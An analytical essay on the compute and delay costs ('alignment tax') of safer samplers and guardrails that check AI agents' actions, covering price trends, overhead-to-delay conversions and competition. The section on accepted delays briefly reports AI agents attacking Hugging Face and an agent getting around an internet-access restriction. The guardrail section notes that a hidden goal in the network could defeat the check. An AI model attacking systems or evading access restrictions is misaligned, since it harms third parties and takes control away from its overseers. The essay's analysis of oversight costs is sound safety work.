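AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The reference page *Alignment Tax* includes money, developer time, extra compute and lost performance in its definition. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits Paul Christiano with popularizing it.

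*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Jan Leike, 2022) defines a performance tax as a loss of capability compared with the unaligned model, a development tax as the effort and money spent on alignment, and a time-to-deployment tax as the delay before a sufficiently aligned model is ready. An explicit sampler mainly incurs the performance tax, because it needs more compute to give an equally good answer.

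Leike measures the performance tax as the extra inference compute needed to recover the lost performance. If the safer model must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%, or an overhead factor of 2. If it generates four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the three extra answers add 30% on average. (Leike gives 40%, which counts the first answer as extra too.) An overhead factor of 10 is a tax of 900%.

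The tolerable overhead depends on the use. Leike thinks that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because API customers can easily switch to another model. For automated alignment research, where AI systems work on making later systems safe, he thinks a factor of 10 or even 100 could be acceptable. Suppose this research would normally use compute worth 1% of the cost of developing the next model. An overhead of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, while multiplying the compute by 64 would raise it to 64%, which is much harder to justify.

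The tax can also be negative. Human evaluators preferred answers from InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to those from the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had less than a hundredth as many parameters. An explicit sampler could similarly offset part of its tax if customers valued something it provides, such as more reliable probabilities.

### Rivals already spend heavily at run time

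Leading models already generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a single forward pass is the wrong baseline for a commercial comparison. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. They cite OpenAI spending about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, about half the measured progress was associated with higher spending per run.

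Agents add to this because a single task can turn into dozens of model calls once an agent searches, uses tools and checks its own work, according to O'Reilly's *This Week in AI*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently doubled about every month. People evidently pay for a lot of run-time compute when they think the result is worth it.

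Some of that spending is weak evidence of whether customers would accept a safety overhead. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the compute that models use because they take on larger tasks from a general increase in inference compute. A customer who pays ten times as much for a task ten times as long pays the same rate, but a customer using a sampler with an overhead factor of 10 pays ten times as much for the same task.

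The overhead factor also depends on whether the sampler replaces the model's reasoning or repeats it for each answer. Suppose an ordinary reasoning model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. A sampler that generates 64 answers of 500 tokens without the reasoning generates 32,000 tokens, about three times as many. If each answer needs its own reasoning, the sampler generates 672,000 tokens, or 64 times as many. The smaller figure is a fair comparison only if the answers are equally good without the reasoning.

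### Turning an overhead into a delay

When prices fall quickly, a more expensive system eventually costs what its rivals cost earlier. If the price of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of r each year, a system with overhead factor F is behind by

12 × ln F / ln r months.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates r very roughly at 5 to 10, and Gundlach and colleagues found the same range for models that offered the best performance for their price. The samplers around language models gave overheads of about 1.6 and 28 in running time, and as much as 64 in tokens:

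| Overhead factor | Delay if prices fall 10-fold a year | Delay if prices fall 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.4 months | 3.5 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 17 months |
| 28 | 17 months | 25 months |
| 64 | 22 months | 31 months |

Falling prices don't shorten the time a safer system takes to match a rival's current price, because the rival gets cheaper too. If a task costs $1 on the rival system and $10 on the safer one today, a 10-fold annual decline brings the safer system to $1 next year, when the rival costs 10 cents. The safer system stays a year behind unless its overhead factor falls or prices fall faster.

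Customers accept some delay. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026. A four-month delay corresponds to an overhead factor of about 1.7 to 2.2 under the formula above. But people who choose open models usually get something in return, such as a lower price or control over their data, and a safer system would also have to offer them some benefit in exchange for the delay.

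### How fast are prices really falling?

Estimates of r differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI put it at about 13 in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). They track the cheapest model that reaches each level of performance on five benchmarks, taking into account how many tokens it uses. At that rate, an overhead factor of 10 corresponds to a delay of about 11 months.

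Prices also fall faster when a capability is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman found that prices fall by 66% a quarter when a level of performance first appears and by 32% a quarter two years later. A system with a tenfold overhead is about six months behind at the first rate and about 18 months behind at the second. Gundlach and colleagues found an even wider range on GPQA-Diamond, from a 31-fold annual price decline for the highest-scoring group of models to a 1.7-fold decline for the lowest.

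These estimates assume a customer who always switches to the cheapest model. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out that real users don't, so they save less. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the price decline if developers train small models to do well on them.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses 21,024 posted prices from many providers to estimate how the price of models on sale depends on capability each month, and how the price at a fixed capability has changed. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a fixed capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. At 40% a year, falling prices would take about four and a half years to offset a tenfold overhead. The estimated price did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

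Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task, which a price per token does not reflect. According to Epoch AI, reaching about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Tokens from the newer model cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold per year.

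Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The November 2026 revision of the paper withdrew the result that an earlier version had reported. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest in Emberson and Roodman's data. Zhu's results therefore don't contradict the 13-fold estimate, but they show how little independent evidence supports it. A 5- to 10-fold decline seems the most reasonable assumption for someone who buys completed tasks and is willing to switch models. The delay could be much longer for someone tied to one provider.

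### Would a sampler get the same savings?

The delay stays constant only if the sampler's costs fall as fast as those of competing systems. A sampler that runs a language model benefits from cheaper chips and more efficient serving, as competing systems do. Chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a further threefold annual decline in costs to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one).

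Some of these algorithmic savings come from moving work into the network's weights. Distillation can train a small model to reproduce results that a larger one reached through long reasoning, and developers can train models to reason more concisely. A system that keeps its search outside the network for safety reasons can't get these savings on the search itself, but it can still use smaller and more concise models to write and score each candidate.

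If rivals' costs fall 10-fold a year and the sampler's fall only 5-fold, an overhead factor of 10 grows to 20 after one year and 40 after two. In the extreme case where the sampler benefits only from better chips, the factor would be about 67 after one year. Better sampling algorithms reduce the overhead, and some have already cut the running time of samplers around language models several-fold.

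A chip shortage would also be worse for samplers than for ordinary models. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and its *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects such a shortage to raise the price of access to the most capable models. The overhead of 1.6 depends on idle GPU capacity, so in a shortage the sampler's overhead would move toward the factor of 64.

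### Scientific research and guardrails

Bengio and his co-authors propose using the Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail, and the acceptable overhead differs greatly between the two. In research, if an ordinary model takes five minutes to propose explanations for an experimental result, a sampler that takes 28 times as long needs two hours and 20 minutes. That wait hardly matters if the next experiment takes a week. If the ordinary answer costs $2 and the experiment costs $5,000, even a factor of 64 adds only $126, so the sampler would be worthwhile if it prevented one wasted experiment in every 39 uses.

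A research tool can also offset the overhead by using a model that only matches last year's best. If the price of a given capability falls 10-fold a year, running a sampler with an overhead factor of 10 on that model costs about as much as running last year's best model did a year ago. The tool's theories will be a year behind the best available, but they may still be useful.

This trade is harder for a guardrail. It must evaluate each action before the agent takes it, and Bengio and his co-authors say that it should be at least as capable as the agent, since a weaker guardrail might not interpret the agent's actions correctly. Its operator must therefore either accept the full overhead on a current model or delay the agent as well.

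This budget uses assumed numbers. An agent writes 540 tokens before each action at 54 tokens a second, so each action takes 10 seconds. The speed of 54 tokens a second is about the normal rate implied by O'Reilly's report of a fast mode that produces 750 tokens a second, 14 times the usual pace. The guardrail runs at the same speed and writes 270 tokens for each possible explanation of what the action would do. The budget leaves out the time to read the agent's log.

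| Guardrail | Tokens per action | Relative to the agent's own | Added wait per action | Time for 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 minutes |
| Direct answer of one token | 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 seconds | 33 minutes |
| One written explanation | 270 | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 64 explanations in parallel, 1.6 times the wait for one | 17,280 | 32 | 8 seconds | 60 minutes |
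| Sequential sampler, 28 times the wait and 12 times the tokens for one | 3,240 | 6 | 140 seconds | 8.3 hours |

The parallel sampler nearly doubles the time for the whole task, which many users might accept, but it uses 33 times as many tokens. The sequential sampler uses far fewer tokens but makes a half-hour task last all day. At 750 tokens a second, the wait would fall to about 10 seconds per action, though hardware that fast may cost more.

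Even 64 explanations may be too few. Suppose each one predicts either harm or no harm, and the guardrail should block any action with at least a 1% chance of harm. If the chance is exactly 1%, all 64 will predict no harm 53% of the time. Fairly strong evidence that the chance is below 1% would require 300 explanations. These would take 81,000 tokens, 150 times as many as the agent writes.

Running the sampler only on doubtful actions takes considerably less compute. If a direct answer sends 5% of actions to the 64-explanation sampler, the average is about 865 tokens per action, or 1.6 times the agent's own token count, and the average added wait is under half a second. The guardrail then depends on the direct answer to identify doubtful actions, so an error in that answer, or a hidden goal in the network that produces it, could let a harmful action through without the sampler running.

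LawZero's Predictor can answer either directly or from proposed statements, but LawZero does not appear to have published how much compute either mode uses. In this example, answering from 64 proposed explanations takes more than 17,000 times as many tokens as answering directly, so an estimate of the system's compute would need to specify how often the Predictor uses each mode and how many statements it considers.

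### What have developers accepted so far?

The compute overheads that developers have accepted for safety seem small. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested networks that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. A version they considered practical to deploy added 23.7% to inference compute, which is an overhead factor of 1.24, or a delay of about one to one and a half months. Anthropic has since described designs that add far less compute.

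Developers have also accepted delays. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and a longer hold, until August 28, on its largest planned run. The Press Trust of India reported that in September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause further training of its most capable models. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 17 test of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, but that doesn't show when training resumed.

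A two-week delay corresponds to an overhead of only 6% to 9% by the conversion above. The comparison is loose because a pause delays one company's new models but lets its existing products keep earning money, while a sampler's overhead applies to every query for as long as the system runs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slowing AI development by "an extra year or two". If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a one-year delay corresponds to an overhead factor of 5 to 10, and a two-year delay to a factor of 25 to 100. An industry that agreed to wait that long could in principle accept most of the overheads measured for samplers around language models. However, Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down, which would put no single company at a disadvantage.

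The overhead a safety-motivated company would accept depends heavily on its competitors, as Anthropic's policy illustrates. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company willing to give up all of a four-month lead could accept an overhead factor of only about two.

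### Would competition remove the overhead?

Recent price competition suggests that a company acting alone would struggle to maintain a large overhead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze their prices within six weeks in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that falling prices make it harder to keep customers, who can expect something cheaper and better within months.

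Delay has also become very expensive. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. If revenue depended only on the capability a company could offer at a given price, a company one year behind would earn about a third as much as OpenAI. Revenue depends on many other things too, but a company that expected even part of that loss would have a strong reason to choose the method that uses less compute.

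Leike gives an example from image generation. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted. He notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the safety measures may not have been the reason.

These pressures weaken if every competitor has to carry the same overhead. A law could require a check of a certain quality before an agent makes large payments or controls industrial equipment. Customers could then no longer avoid the overhead by switching providers, at least where the law applied. They could still hire people instead, so the cost of human labor would limit the overhead. In a study of affordable AI work, Redwood Research considers budgets from a quarter down to a thirty-second of what a human would cost. An agent that costs a thirty-second as much as a person would still be about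 70% cheaper if the overhead multiplied its cost by 10. With the 64-explanation guardrail, which multiplies the agent's tokens by 33, it would cost slightly more than the person.

Liability can also make an expensive guardrail worthwhile for a company. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 64 explanations cost about 17 cents per action. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 million of damage, an expected loss of $1. A guardrail that prevents half of that loss saves society an expected 50 cents per action, which is more than it costs. But if the company would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, the guardrail saves the company only 5 cents per action, and the company has no financial reason to use it. The additional harm the sampler prevents must also justify its extra cost over a cheap direct check.

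For a few high-stakes uses, a developer could probably afford a large overhead factor without any new law. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If a critical use took 0.1% of that, or about $10 million, an overhead factor of 10 would raise its cost to about $100 million, or 1% of that total. Applying the same factor to half of all spending would add about $45 billion a quarter.
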